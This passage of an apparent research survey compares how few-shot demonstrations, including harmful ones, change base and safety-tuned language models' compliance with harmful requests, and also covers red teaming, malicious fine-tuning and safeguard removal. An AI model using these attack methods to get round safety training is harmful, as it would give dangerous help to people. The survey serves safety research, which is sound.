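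The way harmful answers are presented in the prompt may matter as well as their content. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied cases in which a narrow set of bad examples changes a model's answers to unrelated questions. It presented the same harmful answers as demonstrations, as evidence to consult, as the assistant's own earlier turns or as the output of a tool. Harmful content was necessary for the effect but not sufficient, and the effect was stronger when the prompt presented the behaviour as something to continue. Results also varied by model. Gemini followed both the assistant's earlier turns and the tool output, Grok mostly did not follow the tool output, and several other models showed no such difference.

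This fits the inference account, since a harmful answer quoted as evidence implies little about what the next answer will be. In Wang, Chen and colleagues' prompts, every harmful answer filled the same slot that the model's own answer would fill next, so their experiment can't separate the effect of the examples' content from the effect of a format that prompts the model to continue them.

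## How many demonstrations are needed?

Three demonstrations is the usual number. Lin and colleagues chose three for URIAL, and Wang, Chen and colleagues settled on three for harmful requests. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) still uses three question-and-answer pairs because base models don't reliably follow instructions without them. Three are usually enough to make a base model of seven billion parameters or more answer a request, though answers can keep improving as the number rises to ten or more. Whether the model refuses harmful requests depends more on what the demonstrations contain than on how many there are.

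### An answer or a good answer

One or two demonstrations may be enough to establish that answers follow questions. More can still help convey how long, detailed and organised an answer should be. Researchers who only check whether the model answers will therefore tend to report needing fewer demonstrations than researchers who grade the answers.

Zhao and colleagues measured quality on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 requests. A judge model compared each answer with one from GPT-4-Turbo, and they adjusted the win rate for length. They drew the demonstrations at random from SkillMix, a collection of 4,000 questions and answers written with the help of GPT-4-Turbo.

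| Demonstrations | Mistral-7B-v0.2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| 1 | 12.0% | 8.7% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 11.6% |
| 10 | 14.9% | 15.1% |
| 20 | 13.2% | 15.2% |
| 30 | 12.5% | 13.9% |
| 50 | 13.8% | 15.5% |

The first demonstration gave Mistral about three quarters of its largest gain and Llama a little under half. After ten, neither model improved clearly.

On the first questions of MT-Bench, however, the same Mistral model scored 6.61 out of 10 with no demonstrations. Without demonstrations, then, it looks fairly capable on MT-Bench but nearly useless on the other test, although the decoding settings were the same. This is probably because MT-Bench grades each answer by itself, so a plain but adequate answer can get a decent grade and still lose to GPT-4-Turbo almost every time.

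Neither test counts non-answers. Ponce and Etchegoyhen (2025), in *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning*, came closer by counting outputs that ran to the length limit or contained unrequested code. Without demonstrations, these made up 23.75% of the outputs of Llama 3.2 1B and 37% of those of EuroLLM 1.7B, two very small base models. With URIAL's three demonstrations, the figure for Llama was still 13.4%. The true share of non-answers may be higher, because an output that only repeated the question and stopped before the length limit would not be counted. Three demonstrations are evidently not enough for every base model to answer reliably.

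### More demonstrations can mean less compliance

In Wang, Chen and colleagues' experiment with harmful demonstrations, the risk score levelled off at three demonstrations on Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, both from 2023. The score mostly reflects the quality of the answers. Llama-2-7B's five ratings rose by a total of 6.24 points from the zero-shot prompt to the crafted one, but relevance, the rating closest to willingness, rose by only 0.51. We therefore can't infer from the plateau how many harmful demonstrations it takes before a model complies. The score also rose when a larger share of a fixed number of demonstrations was harmful, so the number of demonstrations is hard to interpret without knowing that share.

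With URIAL, adding demonstrations made models safer. Lin and colleagues tested one, three and eight, always with the rules in front.

| Base model | Demonstrations | Prompt tokens | Helpfulness | Depth | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3 | 1,011 | 4.22 | 3.88 | 4.29 |
| Llama-2-7B | 8 | 2,026 | 4.08 | 3.68 | 4.97 |
| Mistral-7B | 3 | 1,011 | 4.57 | 4.18 | 4.92 |
| Mistral-7B | 8 | 2,026 | 4.52 | 4.05 | 5.00 |
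| Llama-2-70B | 1 | 543 | 4.60 | 4.09 | 4.88 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3 | 1,011 | 4.72 | 4.30 | 4.96 |

The largest change was in Llama-2-7B's safety score, which rose when the number of demonstrations increased from three to eight. If the judge gave only whole-number scores, at least 36 of the 200 answers to safety requests scored below 5 with three demonstrations, and at most seven did with eight demonstrations. The model's five other scores fell by between 0.02 and 0.20 points, so its overall average rose from 4.33 to 4.37 only because it includes safety. Lin and colleagues recommend three demonstrations for their balanced performance and lower cost.

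The five extra demonstrations covered mathematics, coding, poetry, a procedure and safety. The longer prompt therefore had a second safety example, which may explain the improvement better than the number of demonstrations does.

*RIDE* (Hua, Qu and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence for this explanation. The researchers tested demonstrations one at a time, scoring an untuned model's answers with and without each one. Twenty demonstrations from a safety dataset raised the safety score by an average of 1.93 points, or 2.19 after GPT-4o rewrote them to refuse and then offer useful advice. Twenty demonstrations of ordinary help changed it by between −0.01 and 0.15 points, whatever their style. The researchers had picked the demonstrations with the largest measured effects, so a typical refusal probably has a smaller effect. Still, friendly, well-organised answers to harmless questions barely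 changed the safety score, which counts against the style account. This suggests that URIAL's rules, rather than its tone, kept Llama-2-70B safe when its only demonstration was about renewable energy.

Ponce and Etchegoyhen extended URIAL to 6, 12 and 24 demonstrations and kept one safety example for every two ordinary ones, so the number of safety examples grew from one to eight. Llama 3.2 1B's safety score rose from 3.51 with three demonstrations to 4.26 with 24, but the gap between its average on the other aspects and that of its tuned version widened from 1.50 points to 1.84.

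Some of that safety gain may come from broken outputs, which seldom contain usable harmful help. Without demonstrations, the two small models scored higher for safety than the larger ones, and Ponce and Etchegoyhen suspect that the judge was scoring poor answers unreliably. But safety and quality can improve together. In Spanish, using twelve demonstrations instead of three raised a Llama model's safety score from 3.69 to 4.85 and brought its other scores closer to those of the tuned version.

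### The plateau for ordinary requests

Zhao and colleagues also tested more demonstrations on MT-Bench, up to 50 for Mistral-7B-v0.2 and 250 for Llama-3.1-8B. Scores on first questions rose with 3, 10 and 20 random SkillMix examples, then stopped improving. Zhao and colleagues put the plateau at 10 to 30 examples. Llama's scores declined slightly beyond 100.

This seems to conflict with Lin and colleagues' finding that eight demonstrations were no better than three on ordinary requests, but the added examples were different. The quality of the examples matters a good deal. On AlpacaEval, three random SkillMix demonstrations gave Mistral a win rate of 12.5%, compared with 8.2% for URIAL's three. Ponce and Etchegoyhen, who had GPT-4 write their extra examples, found that twelve worked best in English for Llama 3.1 8B and EuroLLM 9B, while six worked best in French. On EuroLLM 1.7B, 24 demonstrations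 sharply lowered every score except safety, probably because the prompt filled most of the 4,096 tokens the model can process at once.

Choosing demonstrations carefully can replace adding more. Zhao and colleagues tried each of 100 SkillMix examples as a fourth demonstration after URIAL's three, kept the one that led to the best MT-Bench score, and repeated the search for a fifth and a sixth.

The fourth demonstration raised Llama's score from 6.95 to 7.61 and Mistral's from 7.00 to 7.52. These scores are about as high as the best reached with any number of random examples. The next two demonstrations added only 0.20 for Llama and nothing for Mistral. Since the search used the test questions, these gains are probably overstated. On AlpacaEval, the chosen fourth demonstration raised Llama's win rate from 7.3% to 8.6% but lowered Mistral's from 8.2% to 7.5%. In another test, demonstrations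 chosen for Mistral gave mixed results on two other base models, so the best set for one model may not suit another.

More demonstrations made answers to follow-up questions worse, and eventually worse than with no demonstrations. Every demonstration was a single question and answer, so nothing in the prompt showed how a conversation continues. When Zhao and colleagues added a follow-up question and answer to each of URIAL's three demonstrations, Llama's score on follow-ups rose from 5.31 to 6.44, which solved most of the problem.

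If demonstrations mainly help the model recognise what kind of text it is continuing, as the inference account holds, more of them add little once the model is nearly certain, which would explain the plateau. Translation into a language the model barely knows is different, because each example may contain words and constructions that the model lacks. *An Empirical Study of Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Machine Translation* (2026) found that 250 random examples did only as well as 50 chosen for their similarity to the sentence, and that 1,000 random ones did as well as 250 chosen ones, so scores were still rising far beyond 30 examples.

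### Fine-tuning on the same examples

The examples in a prompt can also serve as training data. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned both base models on between 3 and 4,000 SkillMix examples and compared this with putting the same number in the prompt, as far as they would fit.

On Mistral, prompting and fine-tuning scored almost the same on first questions with up to 50 examples, and fine-tuning kept improving with more. On Llama, prompting scored higher with 3 to 30 examples. Fine-tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 examples to match the best prompting score, which took only 20 to 30. But fine-tuning did better on follow-up questions in both models, even though neither method's examples included follow-ups.

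Part of the advantage of the larger training sets may come from longer training. Zhao and colleagues made six passes over sets of up to 300 examples and 15 passes over sets of 1,000 or more.

*Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) reports an even larger gap, with three examples in the prompt matching fine-tuning on 5,000. In all four base models tested, performance rose and then fell as the prompt got longer, while fine-tuning kept improving with more data.

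Prompting and fine-tuning can produce equally good answers but affect the model differently. With URIAL, Mistral's next-token probabilities differed from those of the unprompted model mainly over the first few tokens of an answer. Fine-tuning on only three examples changed the probabilities more, and the difference persisted through the rest of the answer.

Other comparisons of fine-tuning and in-context learning disagree about which is better. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) attribute the disagreement to differences in model size, unequal numbers of examples and fine-tuning that stopped too early. They gave 18 models the same strings from artificial languages, up to 1,024 at a time, either in the prompt or as training data, and tested whether each model gave valid new strings a higher probability than invalid ones. Fine-tuning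 was generally better on the language the model had seen, and the methods did equally well on other languages. In-context learning also varied far more between models, which is another reason not to assume that the number of demonstrations that works for one model will work for another. But these languages have grammar and no meaning, so the ranking may not hold for requests and refusals.

### Decoding settings

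A model only supplies probabilities, and a separate rule picks each token. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely one. Sampling picks at random, using probabilities adjusted by a temperature T:

P_T(token) ∝ P(token)^(1/T)

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and as the temperature approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding. A repetition penalty makes tokens that have already appeared less likely to appear again.

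Part of URIAL's apparent effect comes from its use of greedy decoding and a repetition penalty of 1.15. With these settings, the full prompt raised Mistral-7B-v0.2's score only from 6.61 to 7.00. That difference is approximate, because the same model scored 6.52 without demonstrations in another of Zhao and colleagues' comparisons.

The base model's score depended heavily on temperature. With URIAL in the prompt, almost all settings gave similar scores, except sampling at a temperature of 1 from the full range of tokens. The tuned version did about equally well with every setting. A base model gives more probability than a tuned one to continuations that aren't answers, and sampling a single token from one of these can lead the rest of the text away from an answer. The repetition penalty helps because base models often repeat the question.

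The number of demonstrations a researcher reports can also depend on the decoding method. In the invented example used earlier to explain Bayes' rule, the probability that the text answers every request was 1% with no demonstrations, then 5%, 20%, 56%, 86% and 97% with one to five. Suppose the model's first token determines whether it answers, and the model starts an answer with these probabilities. With sampling at a temperature of 1, it takes five demonstrations to get answers to at least 95% of requests. With greedy decoding, the model never answers with two demonstrations and always answers with three. Real requests differ in how likely the model is to answer them, so the jump would be less sharp, but researchers using different decoding methods could still report different counts for the same model and prompt.

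Zhao and colleagues did not vary the decoding settings on harmful requests. Greedy decoding could hide a substantial minority of harmful answers if the model was slightly more likely to refuse than to help on most of these requests, or hide refusals if it was slightly more likely to help.

### Counts by base model

The base model matters at least as much as the settings. In a test by Liu, Chen and colleagues, Qwen2.5 models answered every mathematics question without any demonstrations. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) attributes this to the large amount of synthetic text in their pretraining data. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) notes that more and more developers add instruction data before tuning begins, so many newer base models may produce an answer without any demonstrations.

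For some models, the format around the question can matter more than the number of examples. Qwen2.5-Math-7B was less accurate with four demonstrations than with the question alone, but a template written for a different model cut its average accuracy on the same benchmarks to 0.0%. Wang, Dravid and colleagues found that fixing the first two tokens of Olmo-3-7B's answer raised its accuracy on a set of 500 problems from 42% to 78% without any demonstrations. The most effective opening differed from model to model.

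The counts below come from greedy decoding, except in the first row, where the researchers apparently sampled at a temperature of 0.8.

| Base model | Task | Count | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and 13B | Harmful requests, with harmful demonstrations | Levels off at 3 | Average of five GPT-4 ratings |
| Llama-2-7B | Harmful requests, with URIAL | 8 safer than 3 | Safety score from ChatGPT |
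| Llama-2-70B | Ordinary and harmful requests, with URIAL | 1 nearly as good as 3 | Average of six judge scores |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 and Llama-3.1-8B | General instructions | Levels off at 10 to 30 | MT-Bench score, first questions |
| Llama 3.1 8B and EuroLLM 9B | Ordinary requests in English | 12 best of 3, 6, 12 and 24 | Average of five GPT-4 scores |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Ordinary requests in English | 6 best of 3, 6, 12 and 24 | Average of five GPT-4 scores |
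| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics | 0 better than 4 | Share of correct answers |

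## How does a prompted base model compare with tuned models?

With a few demonstrations in the prompt, most base models answer well enough for researchers to compare them with tuned models. Whether a base model then looks safe or dangerous depends on which tuned model it is compared with. Some developers train models to refuse harmful requests, others train them mainly to be helpful, and some people fine-tune models to comply with harmful requests. The same prompted base model could look dangerous next to a model trained to refuse, but safe next to one trained only to be helpful.

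### One base model and its tuned versions

The developers of OLMo 3 released checkpoints from each stage of training, so the models show how much tuned versions of one base model can differ. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve of the 7B checkpoints on 440 requests from SORRY-Bench and 1,200 from AILuminate, two public safety test sets. A judge model, Claude Haiku 4.5, decided whether each final answer substantively helped with the harmful request. "Instruct" is the ordinary assistant, and "Think" writes out its reasoning before it answers.

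| OLMo 3 7B checkpoint | Unsafe answers, SORRY-Bench | Unsafe answers, AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after supervised fine-tuning | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, final version | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after supervised fine-tuning | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, final version | 7.6% | 15.3% |

Supervised fine-tuning brought most of the improvement. Preference optimization then raised the unsafe rate in both branches. The reinforcement learning that followed lowered it again on SORRY-Bench, but neither final version was as safe as the Instruct model had been after supervised fine-tuning.

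The developers also trained several versions by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without supervised fine-tuning. On SORRY-Bench, the version trained on general tasks gave unsafe answers to 55.7% of requests, a higher rate than the base model's. The rate was 35.1% for the version trained on mathematics and 10.3% for the version trained to follow instructions.

A model can become less safe in this way by getting better at answering. The judge counted only substantive help as unsafe, so when the base model just repeated the question, its response counted as safe. Chen, Perin and colleagues saw a similar effect when they tuned Llama 2 on 1,000 helpful examples. But the instruction-following version's low rate of unsafe responses doesn't fit this explanation, and Latif and colleagues point out that the versions differ in both training data and objectives.

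*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports a sharper contrast. Across several model families, base models almost never refused, while their tuned versions refused reliably. Other researchers have measured much higher refusal rates in base models, so the size of the gap depends on the test. The gap can also shrink without training. Wang, Dravid and colleagues tried fixed openings on OLMo's base model, and one of them moved its pattern of refusals towards that of two tuned versions.

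### Tuned models that comply

Some tuned models comply with most harmful requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, September 2026) reported that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, a tuned model from 2024, complied with 69% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and 78% of those in MaliciousInstruct, both public test sets.

They also tested base models with a prompt much like URIAL's. The prompt contained rules, two demonstrations of ordinary help and three of the assistant refusing a harmful request. In the version shown below, the three refusals explained what was wrong with the request but left out stock phrases such as "I can't help with that". Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct judged the models' answers. The last column covers harmless XSTest requests that resemble harmful ones, so a high figure there is good.

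| Model (all from 2024) | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct | Harmless XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base with prompt | 6% | 6% | 81% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tuned | 7% | 4% | 85% |
| Gemma-2-9B, base with prompt | 2% | 7% | 81% |
| Gemma-2-9B, tuned | 3% | 4% | 76% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3, base with prompt | 0% | 4% | 72% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3, tuned | 69% | 78% | 96% |

For Llama and Gemma, five demonstrations and a list of rules produced almost the same balance of refusal and help as the developers' tuning. For Mistral, the prompted base model was far more cautious than the tuned one. The wording of the demonstrations affected this balance. When the three answers also included an explicit refusal, the base models still complied with at most 4% of the harmful requests, but they answered only 49% to 63% of the harmless ones.

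Tuning can also make Mistral's base model cautious. Kim and Kim fine-tuned it on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 refusals with explanations, and the result complied with 1% of AdvBench requests and none from MaliciousInstruct. But it answered only 49% of the harmless XSTest requests, compared with 96% for Mistral's own tuned version. Mistral's version therefore probably complies with so many harmful requests because of how its developers tuned it, not because of something fixed in pretraining.

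Compliance rates for tuned models also vary between tests. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) used 20 requests from JailbreakBench and reported compliance rates of 95% for the same Mistral model and 57% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In Kim and Kim's tests, that Llama model complied with only 4% to 7% of requests. Mistral complied far more often than Llama in both papers, but neither paper's rates can safely be compared with those of a base model tested on other requests.

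Newer models also vary widely. On the two test sets used for OLMo, Latif and colleagues found that three large commercial models gave unsafe answers to between 2.5% and 5.5% of requests, while two reasoning models with 1.5 billion parameters did so for between 53.6% and 58.2%. Results can differ even for the same weights. Turning on the setting that makes Qwen3 models reason before answering raised the 1.7B model's unsafe rate from 31.7% to 40.8%. The 8B model's rate rose from 18.3% to 20.0%, an increase small enough to be chance. Among four tuned models that *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* tested without demonstrations, GPT-OSS-20B complied least and Llama-3.1-8B, the oldest, complied most.

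### A prompt against live attackers

All of these tests use fixed lists of requests. A person who wants harmful help can rephrase a request, change the subject or build up to it over several turns. In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a prompt would hold up against such people. They paid 324 crowdworkers in the United States to get an AI assistant to produce harmful output, a practice known as red teaming, and collected 38,961 attacks. The assistant ran on one of four kinds of model, each in three sizes (2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters):

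- a base model with one example conversation in its prompt, which served as the control;
- a base model prompted with 14 example conversations in which the assistant was helpful, honest and polite, or fine-tuned to imitate the effect of that prompt;
- rejection sampling, in which the model with 14 conversations wrote 16 replies and a second model picked the two least harmful;
- a model that started from the 14 conversations and then went through reinforcement learning from human feedback.

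The researchers assigned the models at random and didn't tell the workers which one they had. At each turn, the worker saw two replies and chose the more harmful one. After the conversation, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. The researchers trained a preference model on the workers' choices from attacks on the 52B model prompted with 14 conversations, then used it to score how harmless each reply was. Each conversation received the score of its most harmful reply.

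The base model with 14 example conversations was no harder to attack than the one with a single conversation, according to the workers' ratings. The preference model's scores also differed little between the two, and at 52 billion parameters the model with one conversation appeared less harmful. Rejection sampling made the models hardest to attack. Reinforcement learning worked better as the models grew, and at the largest size its harmlessness scores matched those of rejection sampling.

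The evidence for the two stronger methods, rejection sampling and reinforcement learning, is less clear than the evidence about the prompt. Rejection sampling used the preference model to select replies and reinforcement learning used it for training, so its scores favour both methods. The workers' ratings confirm the advantage of rejection sampling but show no clear trend with model size for reinforcement learning. Ganguli and colleagues also thought that rejection sampling often avoided harm by being evasive, which would make the assistant less useful.

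Success was also hard to judge. Three other people reviewed 1,000 of the conversations, and their agreement with the original workers was only 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure. Some replies, such as technical instructions, took expertise to judge, and the researchers didn't know whether the workers had it. Noisy ratings could hide a small benefit from the 14 conversations, but the benefit of rejection sampling still showed. About 50 workers made roughly 80% of the attacks, but the main results held when the researchers adjusted for each worker's skill, the harmfulness of their plans and the platform that recruited them.

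### Why the fixed tests looked better

The result surprised the researchers, because the same prompt of 14 conversations had done well in fixed tests the year before. Askell and colleagues gave their models 1,000 text openings, half of them toxic, and scored the continuations for toxicity with an automatic detector. Without the prompt, larger models wrote more toxic text. The prompt reduced toxicity, and for toxic openings the reduction was much greater in models of about 12 billion parameters or more. The prompt also helped the models prefer the better of two answers in a set of about 50 comparisons on avoiding harm.

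Ganguli and colleagues suggest that fixed openings are less adversarial than a conversation with someone who is trying to cause a failure. Simple arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Suppose a worker sees eight replies in a conversation, each with a probability p of being harmful, and that the replies are independent. The probability of seeing at least one harmful reply is

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)⁸

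If a prompt cuts p, the chance that a single reply is harmful, from 50% to 25%, a test that scores single replies will show half as much harm. But an attacker who makes eight independent attempts still has a 90% chance of success, down from 99.6%. Real attackers do better than this because they can see which approach is working and adjust their next message.

The two tests also measured different kinds of harm. A toxicity detector mainly detects offensive language, which a polite assistant tends to avoid. The crowdworkers could also ask for harmful advice, which an assistant can give politely. Across all the models, attacks seeking advice on violence seemed to succeed more often than attempts to elicit offensive language. The example conversations may therefore have changed the assistant's tone more than its willingness to help.

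The comparisons also had different starting points. Askell and colleagues measured toxicity against a model with no prompt, while the control in the red-teaming study already had one example conversation. If that conversation established a polite assistant, the other 13 had less to add. The study is good evidence that 14 conversations protect little better than one, but it can't show how much protection the first one gave because it didn't include a base model without any.

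The inference account suggests a further reason. Once an attacker gets one harmful reply, that reply stays in the text the model is continuing and may act much like a harmful demonstration. The assistant's earlier good behaviour is then no longer the only evidence of how it answers. Ganguli and colleagues didn't test this.

URIAL's high safety scores also come from fixed requests, so they alone can't show whether it would withstand live attackers better than the 14 conversations did. It might, because it includes an explicit refusal and rules against harm, while the conversations had no examples of the assistant resisting a harmful request.

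### Harmful demonstrations and malicious fine-tuning

A prompted base model can also be compared with a tuned model whose safety training someone has tried to undo. Shadow Alignment, a method Yang and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this by fine-tuning a chat model on a small set of harmful examples. Wang, Chen and colleagues applied it to the chat versions of their five models from 2023 and compared the results with those of the base versions given three crafted harmful demonstrations.

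| Model family | Average score, base with demonstrations | Average score, fine-tuned chat model | Relevance, base with demonstrations | Relevance, fine-tuned chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 4.30 | 3.93 | 4.44 | 3.92 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4.15 | 3.75 | 4.25 | 3.28 |
| Llama-2-70B | 4.20 | 3.70 | 4.22 | 3.14 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 3.80 | 3.54 | 4.41 | 4.34 |
| InternLM-7B | 3.99 | 2.96 | 4.30 | 3.74 |

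The base models with demonstrations had the higher average in every family. A clear and truthful refusal raises these averages, but this flaw can't explain the result, because the fine-tuned models also scored lower for relevance, which falls when a model refuses. Multiplying relevance by the mean of depth and detail, as before, widens the gap. Llama-2-70B then scores 0.50 with demonstrations and 0.25 after fine-tuning, and Llama-2-7B scores 0.59 and 0.39.

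These results still don't show that demonstrations are generally more dangerous than malicious fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models started from chat versions, and Llama 2's chat versions had extensive safety training. The fine-tuned Llama 2 models' relevance scores fell from 3.92 at 7B to 3.14 at 70B, which may mean that fine-tuning removed less of the refusal behavior in the larger models. The researchers used the same settings throughout, with 15 passes over the training examples.

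The fine-tuned models also received only the request, while the base models were given three long, detailed answers to imitate. This could explain part of the base models' advantage in detail, where Llama-2-70B scored 3.30 with demonstrations and 2.28 after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the base models on the same harmful examples would have allowed a comparison of prompting and training from the same starting point. Giving the fine-tuned models the same demonstrations would have shown how much the prompt added.

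Other ways of removing safeguards have worked more thoroughly. According to *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), tuned Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models typically comply with fewer than 5% of dangerous biology requests, while versions without their safeguards comply with up to 95%. The unmodified Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct was an exception and complied much more often than the rest of its family. A version of Gemma 2 9B that was altered to prevent refusals complied with every request in the JailbreakBench test. A tuned model without safeguards may therefore comply at least as often as a base model with harmful demonstrations, and it keeps whatever else it learned in tuning.

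### General ability and follow-up questions

A model may comply with a harmful request but lack the ability to answer it well. Zhao and colleagues compared base models prompted with URIAL to their official tuned versions on MT-Bench. Each MT-Bench task has a question and a follow-up, and answers are scored from 1 to 10. The questions are harmless, so the scores measure general ability as an assistant.

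| Model | First question, URIAL | First question, tuned | Follow-up, URIAL | Follow-up, tuned | Average, URIAL | Average, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B (2023) | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 | 7.11 | 7.20 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 | 6.50 | 8.99 |
| Llama-3-70B (2024) | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 | 6.40 | 8.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 | 6.13 | 8.00 |

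Llama-2-70B with URIAL did about as well as its tuned version and was slightly better on first questions. This agrees with Lin and colleagues' results on models from the same period. In the next generation, the tuned model was well ahead, with Llama-3-70B averaging 8.74 when tuned and 6.40 with URIAL. The tuned version had improved a great deal since Llama 2, while the prompted base model's average had fallen.

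Most of the gap for Llama-3-70B comes from follow-up questions, where the tuned model led by 3.42 points, compared with 1.25 on first questions. GPT-4 shows the same pattern. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to URIAL's single-exchange demonstrations. But even with a second exchange added to each demonstration, Llama-3.1-8B scored 6.44 on follow-ups, compared with 7.73 for its tuned version. The lack of follow-up examples therefore accounts for only part of the difference.

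A prompted base model's tendency to lose track of a conversation could make it less useful to someone who wants to do harm, even if it never refuses. A complicated plan may take a long exchange in which the user reports problems and asks for corrections.

MT-Bench can't prove this, however, because it contains no harmful requests. Some harmful requests need only one good answer, and on MT-Bench's first questions the prompted models were much closer to their tuned versions. Wang, Chen and colleagues scored single answers, so their experiment didn't test how well the base models handle follow-ups. The prompts also differed. URIAL's three demonstrations show a general assistant at work, while the harmful demonstrations were written to draw out detailed answers to harmful requests.

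A model with a low MT-Bench score may still have dangerous knowledge. On a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, *The Safety Gap Toolkit* found that accuracy in the Llama 3 family rose from about 55% for the 1B model to about 85% for the 405B model, and that removing the safeguards made no significant difference. The test covered only tuned models and altered versions of them, but the effect of size suggests that most of the knowledge comes from pretraining. If so, a large base model prompted with a few demonstrations could have more knowledge useful for causing harm than a small tuned model that converses better.

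## Do harmful demonstrations erase the gap between base and safety-tuned models?

Three harmful demonstrations were enough to make Llama-2-70B, a base model from 2023, comply with most harmful requests. This result would reveal little about the value of safety training if a safety-tuned model did the same after the same demonstrations. Most comparisons so far can't rule this out, because only the base model received demonstrations. Most of the several tuned models that researchers have tested complied more often after harmful demonstrations. Only one published experiment appears to have given the same harmful demonstrations to a base model and its tuned version, and the tuned version remained more cautious on harmful requests.

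### Closing, persistence and reversal

Let C(θ, D) be the share of harmful requests that a model with weights θ complies with after a prompt D. The gap between a base model and its tuned version is then

G(D) = C(θ_base, D) − C(θ_tuned, D)

where both models receive the same demonstrations and requests, and the same judge scores them. Without demonstrations, the gap is often large. Latif and colleagues' figures for OLMo 3 7B on SORRY-Bench, 39.0% for the base model and 3.9% for the final Instruct version, give a gap of 35.1 percentage points.

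Suppose researchers now put 20 harmful demonstrations before every request. If the base model complies with 92% of requests and the tuned model with 90%, the gap has closed. If the figures are 92% and 30%, the gap has persisted and grown. If they are 75% and 90%, it has reversed. Reversal is plausible because tuned models are usually better at keeping to a conversation, while a base model may drift off the subject even when nothing in the prompt discourages it from helping.

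The scoring rule can determine which of these results a researcher reports. Suppose that, on 100 harmful requests, the base model gives 75 helpful answers, 5 refusals and 20 non-answers, while the tuned model gives 80 helpful answers and 20 refusals. If every response except a refusal counts as compliance, the base model scores 95 and the tuned model 80, a gap of 15 points. If only helpful answers count, the base model scores 75, 5 points below the tuned model.

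Two of the main experiments each tested demonstrations on only one kind of model. Wang, Chen and colleagues gave harmful demonstrations to base models, but used the chat versions only for malicious fine-tuning. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, tested only safety-tuned models and named base models as a subject for future work. Comparing the two sets of results would not measure the gap, because the experiments used different demonstrations, requests and judges.

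### Up to 128 demonstrations for four tuned models

Dai and Patel asked what a tuned model learns from a conversation in which the assistant has helped with everything so far. It might learn that the assistant always complies, in which case a harmless example should have as much effect as a harmful one. It might learn only from the harmful examples, or both kinds might affect it in different ways.

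The demonstrations appeared as earlier turns of a conversation. Their number varied from 4 to 128, and the harmful share was 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. The 1,404 test requests came from HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and the WildGuard test set, and the models answered each request twice, each time after a different random draw of demonstrations. The WildGuard classifier labeled each answer as a refusal or not, and every answer that wasn't a refusal counted as compliance. This rule is reasonable for tuned models because they seldom produce non-answers.

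Without any demonstrations, GPT-OSS-20B complied with 10.3% of the requests, OLMo-3.1-32B with 15.7%, Gemma-4-31B with 22.4% and Llama-3.1-8B, a model from 2024, with 33.8%. Only Llama, OLMo and Gemma complied more as the harmful share of the demonstrations rose. For these three models, statistical tests rejected the hypothesis that compliance depends only on the total number of demonstrations, at every total from 4 to 128.

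The rise was not always large. With 64 demonstrations, 48 of them harmful, the tuned Llama model's compliance rose 17.0 points, from about 34% with no demonstrations to 51%. With 32 harmful demonstrations it rose 7.0 points. With 16 harmful and 48 benign demonstrations it fell 10.5 points, although 16 is far more than the three harmful examples that Wang, Chen and colleagues gave their base models. The same mixtures raised Gemma's compliance by roughly 30 to 45 points.

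The order of the demonstrations mattered too. With 32 harmful and 32 benign demonstrations, rearranging them changed compliance by about 35 points in Gemma, 19 in Llama and 13 in OLMo, but by only one or two in GPT-OSS-20B. The larger changes could easily hide a gap between a base model and its tuned version, or make one appear where none exists, so both models need to receive the demonstrations in the same order.

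In another test, Dai and Patel separated compliance from style by starting every demonstrated answer with a neutral label and counting how often the models copied it. Llama used the label in 86.9% of its refusals, while Gemma almost never copied a demonstrated opening when it refused. At least in Llama, a model can imitate the style of the demonstrations without imitating their compliance, which counts against the idea that demonstrations work mainly through style.

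### The effect of benign demonstrations on the odds

To estimate the effect of each kind of demonstration, Dai and Patel fixed the number of harmful ones at 8, 16 or 32, varied the number of benign ones and fitted a logistic regression:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁ · ln(N_h + 1) + β₂ · ln(N_b + 1)

P is the probability of compliance, N_h the number of harmful demonstrations and N_b the number of benign ones. The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of compliance. If β₂ is negative, benign demonstrations make the model more cautious, and if it is positive, they make it more compliant.

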